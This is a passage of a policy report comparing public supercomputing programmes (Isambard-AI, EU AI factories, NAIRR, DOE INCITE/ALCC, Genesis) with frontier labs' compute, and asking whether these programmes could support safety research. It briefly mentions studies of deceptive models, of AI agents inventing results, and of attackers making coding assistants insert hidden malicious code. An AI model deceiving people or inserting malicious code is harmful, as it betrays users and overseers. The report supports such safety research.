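| JUPITER | about 24,000 Nvidia | in the EuroHPC network | no figure |
| Largest EU AI factories | about 25,000 each | opening gradually from 2026 | no figure |
| EU AI gigafactories | over 100,000 each | planned | 100–250 MW each |
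| Lux (with AMD) | no total given | announced | no figure |
| Discovery | no total given | announced | no figure |
| Doudna | no total given | announced | no figure |
| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | due in 2026 | about 24 MW (estimate) |
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | announced, no date | about 240 MW (estimate) |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 820,000 H100-equivalents (projected for June 2026) | in service | 1,037 MW |
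| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million H100-equivalents (projected for July 2026) | in service | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million H100-equivalents (projected for November 2026) | in service | 824 MW |

The US Department of Energy's March 2026 timeline lists Lux, Discovery and Doudna without chip counts. The power figures for the private sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate for Isambard-AI assumes that its chips need as much power as those in Colossus, about 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling and networking. The figure for the Argonne machines is 2.4 kilowatts per chip, which Epoch AI appears to assume for Blackwell chips elsewhere.

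Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Judging by Epoch AI's record of the biggest data centres, the largest private site passed that size between February and June 2025, and the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Solstice had been running in November 2026, it would therefore have been roughly a year and a half behind the largest private site. An AI factory with 25,000 H100-class chips would have far less capacity than the 80,000 H100-equivalents that one Google site already had in August 2024.

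Advertised speeds can make public machines look closer to the frontier than this. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports a claim of 2,200 "AI exaflops" for Solstice and Equinox together, and warns that the number needs decoding. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per chip, eight times the speed Epoch AI lists for a Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips run faster when each number has fewer bits, so the claim probably refers to a 4-bit format. Sunrise's advertised 6.76 exaflops is about 10¹⁶ per chip, while the figure for Isambard-AI in Gilham's talk is only 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip, in an 8-bit format. Because the three advertised figures use different kinds of arithmetic, the calculations below use 16-bit speeds throughout.

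### How much computing a frontier model takes

Developers of closed models rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates it from public information and labels each estimate by how reliable it is. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it considers relatively precise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative. Epoch based it on the likely size of an earlier Claude model and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

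For some models, Epoch can estimate training compute only from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is large for ranking two rival models, but it matters much less for judging whether a public machine needs three months or seven years.

The list includes no model released in 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, so there is no Epoch estimate for this year's closed models. The nearest substitute is Epoch's long-run trend, which shows training compute for frontier language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

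The trend may overstate the size of the largest recent runs, because labs have found ways to get better models from the same compute. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A public lab might therefore not have to match the largest run, but it would still have to match runs much larger than GPT-4's. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first model in its data to reach that level was Grok 3, in February 2025.

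### How long a public machine would take

The time a machine needs for a training run is

days = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second each, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At 40% utilisation, the figure that Pilz and colleagues use, the whole machine performs

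5,448 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

Isambard-AI would take about 107 days to repeat GPT-4's training, which used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating Grok 4's training, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take it 2,685 days, or more than seven years.

The same calculation for a 25,000-chip AI factory requires a guess about chip speed, since EuroHPC promises only "advanced AI processors". In the table, the factory's chips are assumed to be as fast as Isambard-AI's. The Solstice figure uses Epoch's 16-bit speed for a Blackwell, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

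| Training run | FLOP | Isambard-AI | 25,000-chip AI factory | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 107 days | 23 days | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years | 176 days | 17 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |
| A run five times Grok 4's | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 37 years | 8 years | 289 days |

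Isambard-AI could therefore train a model on the scale of the 2023 frontier, but nothing near the 2025 frontier. An AI factory might manage the lower end of the 2025 frontier if one team had the whole machine for half a year. The same factory with Blackwell chips would be two and a half times as fast and could finish Grok 4's training run in about 230 days. Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwells, is almost exactly as fast as the AI factory in the table, although it has fewer than half as many chips.

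Solstice is the exception. If it is built as announced, a lab that could use the whole machine could complete the largest training run that Epoch knows of within two months.

These times are probably too short, because 40% is above Epoch's range for pre-training. At 25%, the middle of that range, the GPT-4 run on Isambard-AI would take 172 days and the Grok 4 run nearly 12 years. A team that trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers now do, could recover some of the added time. Neither adjustment changes which runs are feasible on Isambard-AI.

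### What the final run leaves out

A lab that had Isambard-AI for exactly 107 days could train something like GPT-4 only if it had already chosen the data, the model's design and dozens of settings. Companies make these choices by running experiments, which appear to take up most of their research compute. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has explained that a lab wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits a large amount of compute to one long run.

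Pilz and colleagues compared the largest industry supercomputers with the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that the machines consistently had about ten times the performance the runs required. Companies could do a record training run on part of a machine and use the rest for experiments or customers. Training a model three years behind the frontier would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than three months. If the run failed halfway, the British programme would have no other machine of that size to use, unless Zenith turns out to be much larger than its sister machine.

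A lab's total capacity is therefore a better basis for comparison than its largest run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch calculates that a lab with a million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at the same time. Isambard-AI has less than half a percent of Anthropic's capacity. Solstice would have about a fifth, although Anthropic uses some of its capacity to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and half of its capacity at the end of that year would be more than three times Solstice's.

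### What one project gets

No ordinary user gets a whole public machine. Some access routes are limited to a share of the machine, such as 20% for EuroHPC's AI route, and most programmes also cap each award. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Equinox and Solstice, so researchers may not be able to use every chip.

Some capacity also has to stay idle. Gilham writes that AI researchers need to work interactively, seeing the result of each attempt at once, and that Isambard-AI therefore puts fast access ahead of total utilisation. This is sensible for a shared machine, since a researcher who waits two days to find a typo gets little done, but it means the machine delivers fewer hours than its chip count implies. On Zenith, a common tool for spreading a training job over many chips did not yet work across nodes during early access, so users had to launch larger jobs another way.

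Private sites have the same problem to some extent. Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre may not be devoted to one training run, and companies can divide a site among many users. But a company can free up capacity for a run it considers important, whereas a public programme would have to break its promises to hundreds of other projects to do so.

Awards of 10,000, 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours illustrate the range. On a chip like Isambard-AI's at 40% utilisation, one GPU hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so these awards provide 1.4 × 10²², 7.1 × 10²² and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest is a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and 0.4% of Grok 4's. It is also twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V2, according to the figures Epoch used to check its method. The 50,000-hour award is about a tenth of what Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model in the same set. An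 award of that size is enough for controlled experiments on small models, but not for repeating them on models as large as those companies sell.

Existing public machines are already large enough for tests on published models, because testing, unlike training, mainly requires enough memory to hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. One Zenith node has eight chips with 288 gigabytes each, or about 2,300 in total, so it could hold the whole model. On Isambard-AI, whose chips have 96 gigabytes each, the model would need three nodes. An award of 10,000 GPU hours would keep a Zenith node running for 52 days.

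### What the hours are worth

The value of a GPU hour depends on what the researcher would otherwise pay. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the price of an H100 hour at about $2 to $12 and cites a market median of about $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out chips, but Amazon's price is within his range. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists it as $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved and paid for in advance.

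The table shows what the awards are worth at $3.39 and $5.97 an hour, compared with the $12 billion a year that Anthropic appears to spend on research compute.

| GPU hours | FLOP | Rental value | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | $34,000–60,000 | about 2 minutes |
| 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² | $170,000–300,000 | 7–13 minutes |
| 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | $4.7–8.4 million | 3.5–6 hours |
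| 47.7 million (all of Isambard-AI for a year) | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | $160–285 million | 5–9 days |

For a university group, $34,000 of free computing can make an experiment possible, and $5 million is more than most groups could raise for chips alone. But these sums are tiny as a replacement for a frontier lab's revenue. To match Anthropic's research compute at these prices, a government would need between 42 and 74 machines the size of Isambard-AI and would have to give every hour on them to one lab.

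A year on a 25,000-chip AI factory would be worth roughly $0.7–1.3 billion if the chips were H100-class. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median price of $5.45 an hour for a chip of the newest generation in November 2026. At that rate, a year of Solstice would be worth $4.8 billion, or about 40% of Anthropic's research compute and a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The true value could be much higher, because the median includes some chips much weaker than Solstice's Blackwells.

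These valuations go out of date quickly. In 2024 Gilham priced Isambard-AI against Amazon's machines at about $12.50 per chip per hour, which made a year of the whole system worth nearly $600 million. That is at least twice its value at the prices above, though he used a rate for immediate rental rather than reserved blocks. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40% in 2026 as demand for Claude and other models grew. Gilham also questioned whether anyone could rent that many chips at all, a doubt that matters more in a shortage.

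### The public share of AI computing

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and classified them by owner. Governments and universities' share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest belonged to projects with mixed ownership or substantial public funding.

The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain. They probably overstate the public sector's share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. If companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports, Isambard-AI accounts for about one in every 3,700 of them.

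Public computing has grown by about 1.8 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, while private computing has grown by 2.7 times. At those rates, public computing shrinks by a third relative to private computing every year, and its share would be below a tenth by the end of 2026. The gap between the largest machines has widened too. In March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, though it could still have repeated GPT-4's training in about two weeks. Colossus 2 has since overtaken both machines.

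Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, larger machines produce more capable AI, and more capable AI attracts users and further investment. This cycle complicates the idea of replacing revenue with public supercomputer time. Customers and investors keep funding a company's computing growth, but public computing grows only when a government decides to buy another machine. To keep a lab without customers at the frontier, a government would have to buy a new machine every year or two and spend more each time. Hardware costs for the leading machines have roughly doubled annually, and Pilz and colleagues project that a single system will cost $200 billion in 2030 if the trend continues.

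A government could instead rent chips for a safety lab from cloud companies, which would avoid waiting years for a new supercomputer. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of the hardware they use and own very little of it. But the government would have to outbid commercial labs for scarce chips. Much of the money would also go to the companies whose power worried AI Now and Data & Society, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

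## The US National AI Research Resource: who gets time and for what

The NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 to distribute what other organisations contribute. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners provide computing time, datasets, AI models and software. Researchers apply with a short project description, and successful applicants pay nothing.

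### What the partners contribute

Much of the pilot's computing comes from federally funded machines at university centres. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. That is a quarter of Isambard-AI's total. The largest of the five, Vista in Texas, has 608. Older Nvidia chips on the list bring the total to about 3,500. Pilot users share some of these machines with users of ACCESS, another programme through which the NSF allocates time.

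Companies contribute cloud computing, software and access to their models. In January 2026 Microsoft, IBM and the cloud company Voltage Park were offering cloud time, but Dahan and colleagues listed the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as paused. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) puts the company's contribution at one million H100 hours. That is about 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year and is worth $3.4–6 million at the rental prices used above. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to their models, so a lab that might in theory rely on public compute is currently a donor.

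Demand far exceeds supply. OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software, reports in *One Year In* that researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU hours in the pilot's first year. The 3,500 Nvidia chips could provide only about 30 million hours a year, even if the pilot had exclusive use of them.

### How a project gets an award

Applicants for research time write up to three pages on the project's goal, the computing and technical help it needs, and the team. Reviews run roughly monthly, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that contributes resources, then decides what each selected project will receive. It can cut the amount requested or offer a different machine. Applicants hear within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks.

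Dahan and colleagues describe four types of allocation:

| Type | Purpose | Amount | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | most research projects | whatever the applicant can justify | up to 12 months | within 3 months |
| Start-Up | trying out a machine, preparing a larger request | capped, on one resource | up to 3 months | within 2 weeks |
| Educational | university courses and training | based on student numbers | length of the course | similar to research |
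| Deep Partnership | close collaboration with one contributor | varies by partner | varies | varies |

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows applicants what a good research request looks like. In one example, a team plans about 200 training runs and knows from earlier work that each takes about 500 hours on an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100. The team requests 50,000 GPU hours for half the work and 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips for the other half. Michael and Middelkoop rate this request as excellent because a reviewer can check every step of the calculation. They criticise another request, for 18,000 hours on four-chip servers, because its arithmetic does not lead to that total.

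Deep Partnerships can be larger. Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants, reports in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* that Nvidia offers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. With the usual eight chips per server, the minimum is about 23,000 GPU hours. The article also reports that selected teams can use thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led from the University of Texas.

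The pilot began with a first round of 35 projects in 2024. It had supported more than 250 after a year, according to OpenMined, and more than 800 by September 2026, according to NSF. These counts do not measure how much of the demand the pilot met, because the matching committee can approve a project and give it fewer hours than the researchers requested.

### Who can apply, and what they owe in return

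The *NAIRR Program* page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF) gives the eligibility rules for the call that opened in May 2024. Universities, nonprofits, federal research centres, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies could apply. Startups and small businesses could apply only if they had federal grants. Dahan and colleagues were less specific in 2026, writing that commercial organisations "may be eligible", depending on the resource. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, though most resources do not require US citizenship.

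OpenMined reports that 69% of requests in the pilot's first year came from R1 universities, the American category for those that do the most research, and only 5% from nonprofits. The pilot was meant to widen access, but the R1 share is close to what it was on older national research computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a 2026 paper on access to the field, found that R1 researchers made up about 71% of users on those computers from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

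The pilot requires little paperwork. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Columbia University's guide for its staff, the pilot asks for a few paragraphs after one month and again after six, then a three-page final report. It also publishes each project leader's name and the project's abstract.

A more serious condition is that project leaders must publish their results and, as far as possible, make everything the project produces public. This suits most academics but is awkward for a team that studies deception by training a model to deceive people, since the team may have good reasons not to release the model. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to deal directly with the computing providers instead.

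### How safety lost first place

When the NAIRR Pilot began, its first priority was safety, ahead of healthcare, the environment and education. The theme of its first call was "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the same phrase used in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The call covered work on testing AI systems, making them more accurate while controlling bias, making them easier to interpret and harder to attack, and finding better ways to assure that a model "obeys safety guarantees".

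That priority lasted only a few months. The May 2024 call listed 13 focus areas, and the ninth was research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". The others included cancer treatment, farming and advanced manufacturing.

None of the six focus areas on the current list contains the word "safety". The closest is the first, "Advancing AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust." Michael and Middelkoop marked this list as updated in a presentation on 29 September 2025. The NSF had already used "interpretability, security, and trust" for one of NAIRR's goals on 2 September, and Columbia's guide gives the older list alongside a webinar from April 2025, so the change probably came between those months, under President Trump. But the larger demotion of safety, from the theme of the whole call to one area in 13, happened while Biden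 was still in office.

The new wording harms safety researchers less than the missing word might suggest. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a large part of technical safety research, and the pilot's staff still give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. A researcher who wants to know whether a model conceals its intentions can honestly call that a question of trust. But the same priority also covers AI for scientific discovery, so a safety proposal now competes with a much broader field.

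NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five of the resource's 800 projects, and two of them concern safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The other three projects identify farm pests, plan treatment for cervical cancer and test how well AI can untie knots. The share of safety projects among all 800 is probably not two in five, since an agency picks such examples to show variety.

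### What kinds of safety work an award can support

An ordinary award is far too small to train a frontier model. Even with sole use of Vista, a team would need more than two and a half years to repeat GPT-4's training, on the same assumptions as for Isambard-AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that all the compute the early pilot had allocated could probably have trained GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. CSET left out 750,000 hours that were not tied to a specific machine, but adding them would still not have provided enough compute for GPT-4.

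The GB200 offer comes closest to frontier scale. A team with 2,000 of those chips for a month at 40% utilisation could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a quarter of GPT-4's training compute but only about 1% of Grok 4's. That would be an unusually large award for a university, and could produce a model large enough to make safety results more convincing.

Controlled experiments on smaller models are a much better fit. The 50,000 GPU hours in Michael and Middelkoop's example would cover about 100 training runs on A100s. H100s ran the example team's model about twice as fast, so the award equals about 25,000 H100 hours, or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. A safety group comparing small models trained with and without deceptive examples could train each version enough times to tell a real effect from chance. The twelve-month limit is also less of a problem for such a group than for a lab that has to keep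 up with the frontier.

Researchers can also use the pilot to test existing models. They can run a published model on one of the federal machines and examine its internals, or use donated credits to query a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Using the credits can compromise a researcher's independence. Because every contributor has a representative on the matching committee, a team that wants to use Anthropic's credits to look for faults in Claude may have to reveal its plans to Anthropic first. Applicants can ask to keep a proposal from the private partners, but only if they request government resources alone. Nothing suggests that a company has used its place on the committee to block an unwelcome study. Still, a researcher who wants to test a closed model without warning its developer would do better to pay for access.

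### Whether a frontier lab could apply

Anthropic could not have applied under the May 2024 rules because it is not a small company. The looser 2026 wording leaves some room for commercial applicants, but Anthropic would have little reason to apply. Staff from the participating organisations, including OpenAI, could read its proposal, and it would have to publish the results. Even a generous award would provide only as much compute as Anthropic's research uses in minutes.

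A nonprofit safety lab in the United States could apply for time, and may have several projects running at once. But each award covers a particular study that the team is ready to start, not the lab's general work. LawZero could not apply from Montreal. It would need an American partner or an eligible organisation of its own in the United States, and everyone who used the time would have to work there.

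So the pilot fits Zegura's aim. To support a lab that wanted to give up its customers, NAIRR would need multi-year awards, rules that let recipients keep dangerous models private, and a way to commit much of its computing to one organisation.

### From pilot to lasting programme

In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a long-term service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award (number 2616251) is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a single website for applicants, provide training and support, and coordinate the organisations that contribute. One of its leaders said the centre was aligned with the Genesis Mission.

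None of the $35 million buys computing for researchers. The NSF's terms prohibit spending it on research projects, the hardware those projects use, or competitions to choose new machines. The money should make the existing supply easier to use, which matters to a small group without a supercomputing specialist, but it will not reduce the shortage. The NSF will review the centre after two years and can renew the award for another five years.

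The task force that designed NAIRR recommended a much larger budget in its January 2023 final report, $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing, data and other resources. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the report also suggested beginning with a pilot. Even the full budget would have averaged only about $430 million a year, which Anthropic appears to spend on research compute in 13 days.

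The NSF is also starting State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a programme that will bring together universities, governments, companies and philanthropists to give more people access to computing and train them to use it. The hubs could help universities that rarely apply to NAIRR now. They would also spread computing across the country, but a large training run needs its chips in one place.

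Congress has not made NAIRR permanent, although a Granted AI headline calls it that. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* pointed out that Congress had not fully authorised or funded it. Senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026, but that September the government technology news site MeriTalk still described NAIRR as lacking permanent status. Until the bill passes, NAIRR depends on what the NSF can spare from its budget and what companies choose to give. The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, so the agency will soon have to decide how researchers get time on its other machines.

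## The US Department of Energy's supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy owns supercomputers, so it can give a single project far more time than NAIRR usually can. Its annual competitions for that time predate the Genesis Mission and have settled, public rules, while some important terms of Genesis are still vague. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the power use of all the department's supercomputers at about 230 MW, roughly a quarter of what one industry system, Colossus 2, uses.

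### INCITE and ALCC

Outside researchers get time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, mostly through two competitions. The larger is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), and the other is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which the department's Office of Science runs. The directors of the two computing centres also give out a small pool of time at their discretion. All three routes award time in node-hours, or the use of one server for one hour.

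The terms below come from INCITE's policy document (2024) and the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. The ALCC average is calculated from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025), which reports 56 winning projects.

| | INCITE | ALCC | Directors' pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of machine time | up to 60% | 10–30% | up to 10% |
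| Size of award | usually 500,000–2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora | about 680,000 node-hours on average | generally small |
| Length | 1–3 years, with a yearly review | 1–3 years, with a yearly renewal | varies |
| Subject | any science or engineering that needs such a machine | the department's own mission | test runs and the centres' priorities |
| Applications | once a year | once a year | at any time |

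A Frontier node has four AMD MI250X chips, each with a peak speed of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 1 million node-hours would yield about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly more than the award of 1.4 million GPU hours valued above, and equivalent to a few hours of Anthropic's research compute. An award of 2 million node-hours would be enough to train a model with about four times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2, a substantial amount for a safety group that wants to repeat an experiment on a larger model.

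Some projects get more computing time by combining machines. For 2026, a nuclear physics team at Oak Ridge won 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine (INCITE, 2026). The programme also supports training AI models. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) lists an award of 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials, large models that other researchers can adapt to many tasks. It highlights ten of the 75 awards for 2026, and none of those ten concerns AI safety.

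A panel of outside scientists judges the merit and likely impact of each INCITE proposal, and computing specialists check whether the team's software can use the machine well. Technical readiness alone is not enough to win an award. The panels typically consist of specialists in fields such as materials science, biology, engineering and chemistry, so a proposal to study deception in language models might not get reviewers who know the subject.

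The process is also slow for a fast-moving field. Applications for 2027 closed in June 2026, with results due in November and access from January, according to INCITE. By the time computing starts, the developer may have replaced the frontier model a team wanted to study. In the 2026 round, applicants submitted 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects won time. Newcomers usually fare worse. Historically, only the best quarter to a third of new proposals succeed, and the committee may cut the hours of those that do.

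INCITE has much looser eligibility rules than NAIRR. Applicants can be anywhere in the world, need no American partner and can work for a company. LawZero could therefore apply from Montreal. A 2026 award gave Anouar Benali of the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to design drugs that target RNA. Anthropic could presumably apply too, but an award would equal only a few hours of its research compute, which is little gain for a long proposal.

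Open research under INCITE is free, but users who want to keep data or results proprietary must pay the full cost. They must also go through the same peer review as everyone else, so a company can't buy a place outright. The charge denies a subsidy to labs that want to train a model to sell, which a programme for replacing revenue would also have to do. But it could create difficulties for a nonprofit that wants to withhold a dangerous model's weights. The rule seems intended for commercial secrets, so a safety lab would need to settle with the centre beforehand whether secrecy for other reasons counts as proprietary use. The lab would also have to accept some security risk, because the centres warn that they "cannot guarantee zero risks to information stored on their systems".

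ALCC has narrower terms. An applicant must name one of the department's research areas, such as fusion, nuclear physics or advanced computing, and a programme manager or sponsor who backs the work. The department may reject a proposal without a full review if it is unrelated to the department's mission. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*, ALCC has no fully proprietary option, even at full price, but industrial projects can do some proprietary work if they release a meaningful set of results.

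It also gives no money. Every ALCC project needs approved funding from another source for the whole period of its award, so a safety group without money for salaries can't use free hours to get started. INCITE awards don't depend on where a team's money comes from, and each project gets a specialist, typically with a PhD, who advises on the science and the software but usually handles four or five projects at once.

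Both programmes can take back hours from teams that fall well behind. An INCITE team that runs out early can keep submitting jobs, but they wait behind everyone else's. INCITE also discourages "umbrella proposals", which bundle several loosely connected studies into one request. A lab would therefore have to win time for each research question separately, as with NAIRR, though each award might be many times larger. The directors' pool is probably better for a small exploratory study, since its managers take applications all year.

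### The executive order and its platform

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science and energy research with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That goal does not include making AI itself safer. In the passages Lockwood quotes, the order prioritizes advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

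The order's main instrument is the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. Trump wanted computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference", so the platform could in principle support all three kinds of frontier safety work. But he told the energy secretary to identify computing that the government and its industry partners already had, which Lockwood reads as redirecting existing investment.

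In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). One part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, will let researchers train and run large models across the department's machines without moving their data by hand between laboratories (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*). A separate group of laboratory teams, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, develops models and shared software. The department lists a "Safety and Security" team in the consortium, along with teams for model evaluation and "AI Self Improvement". The name could cover anything from keeping out hackers to testing whether AI agents follow instructions, but the team is the closest thing Genesis has to a standing safety group.

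Access rules were still unfinished in the spring of 2026, when experts from across the department were drawing up the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The department has promised to open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". Access for a foreign or newly founded safety lab will depend heavily on how the department defines "qualified". FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that by July users from any partner institution could sign on once with their own organisation's credentials.

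The order makes access to data subject to classification, privacy and intellectual property protections. Teams that win funding typically keep ownership of their inventions, and the government gets rights to use them (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). A safety lab might prefer this to NAIRR's requirement that projects make nearly everything public. But the lab would also give rights to its inventions to a government that uses Genesis for weapons work. The challenges the mission added in July 2026 include designing weapons components faster, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

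### The awards and what they pay for

Genesis gives its award winners money as well as computing. In March 2026 the department invited teams to apply for a share of $293 million. Phase I awards were to be $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July it selected 278 teams from 342 institutions, mostly for Phase I, and allocated about $250 million. The largest project, a three-year effort to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply, accounts for $60 million of that.

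The typical award is small by comparison. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes a Siemens Energy power grid project that received $469,000, less than the advertised minimum. Siemens keeps $120,000 and Los Alamos National Laboratory gets $250,000. A safety group with a similar share could hire one or two engineers for nine months, which it could not do with free computing hours from ALCC.

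In October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 by its own count (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, has said that more than 5,000 teams submitted proposals. About 6% therefore succeeded, which made competition far stiffer than for INCITE.

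Winners can use the platform's high-performance computing, AI agent software and advanced models. They reach commercial models through the Model Access Gateway, where a researcher picks a model and generates a key without arranging a purchase. Neither the award announcements nor the platform description promises each team a fixed number of GPU hours. A team can therefore count on its cash more than on its computing, whereas the reverse is true under INCITE.

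No known award has gone to AI safety research. None of the 21 topics in the call for proposals was AI safety; they included fusion, biotechnology, critical minerals, particle accelerators and the power grid. Four topics, including "AI for Scientific Reasoning" and "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", covered needs that many fields share. A researcher could perhaps have applied under one of these four to study whether an AI agent invents experimental results, if the proposal presented this as a problem for science.

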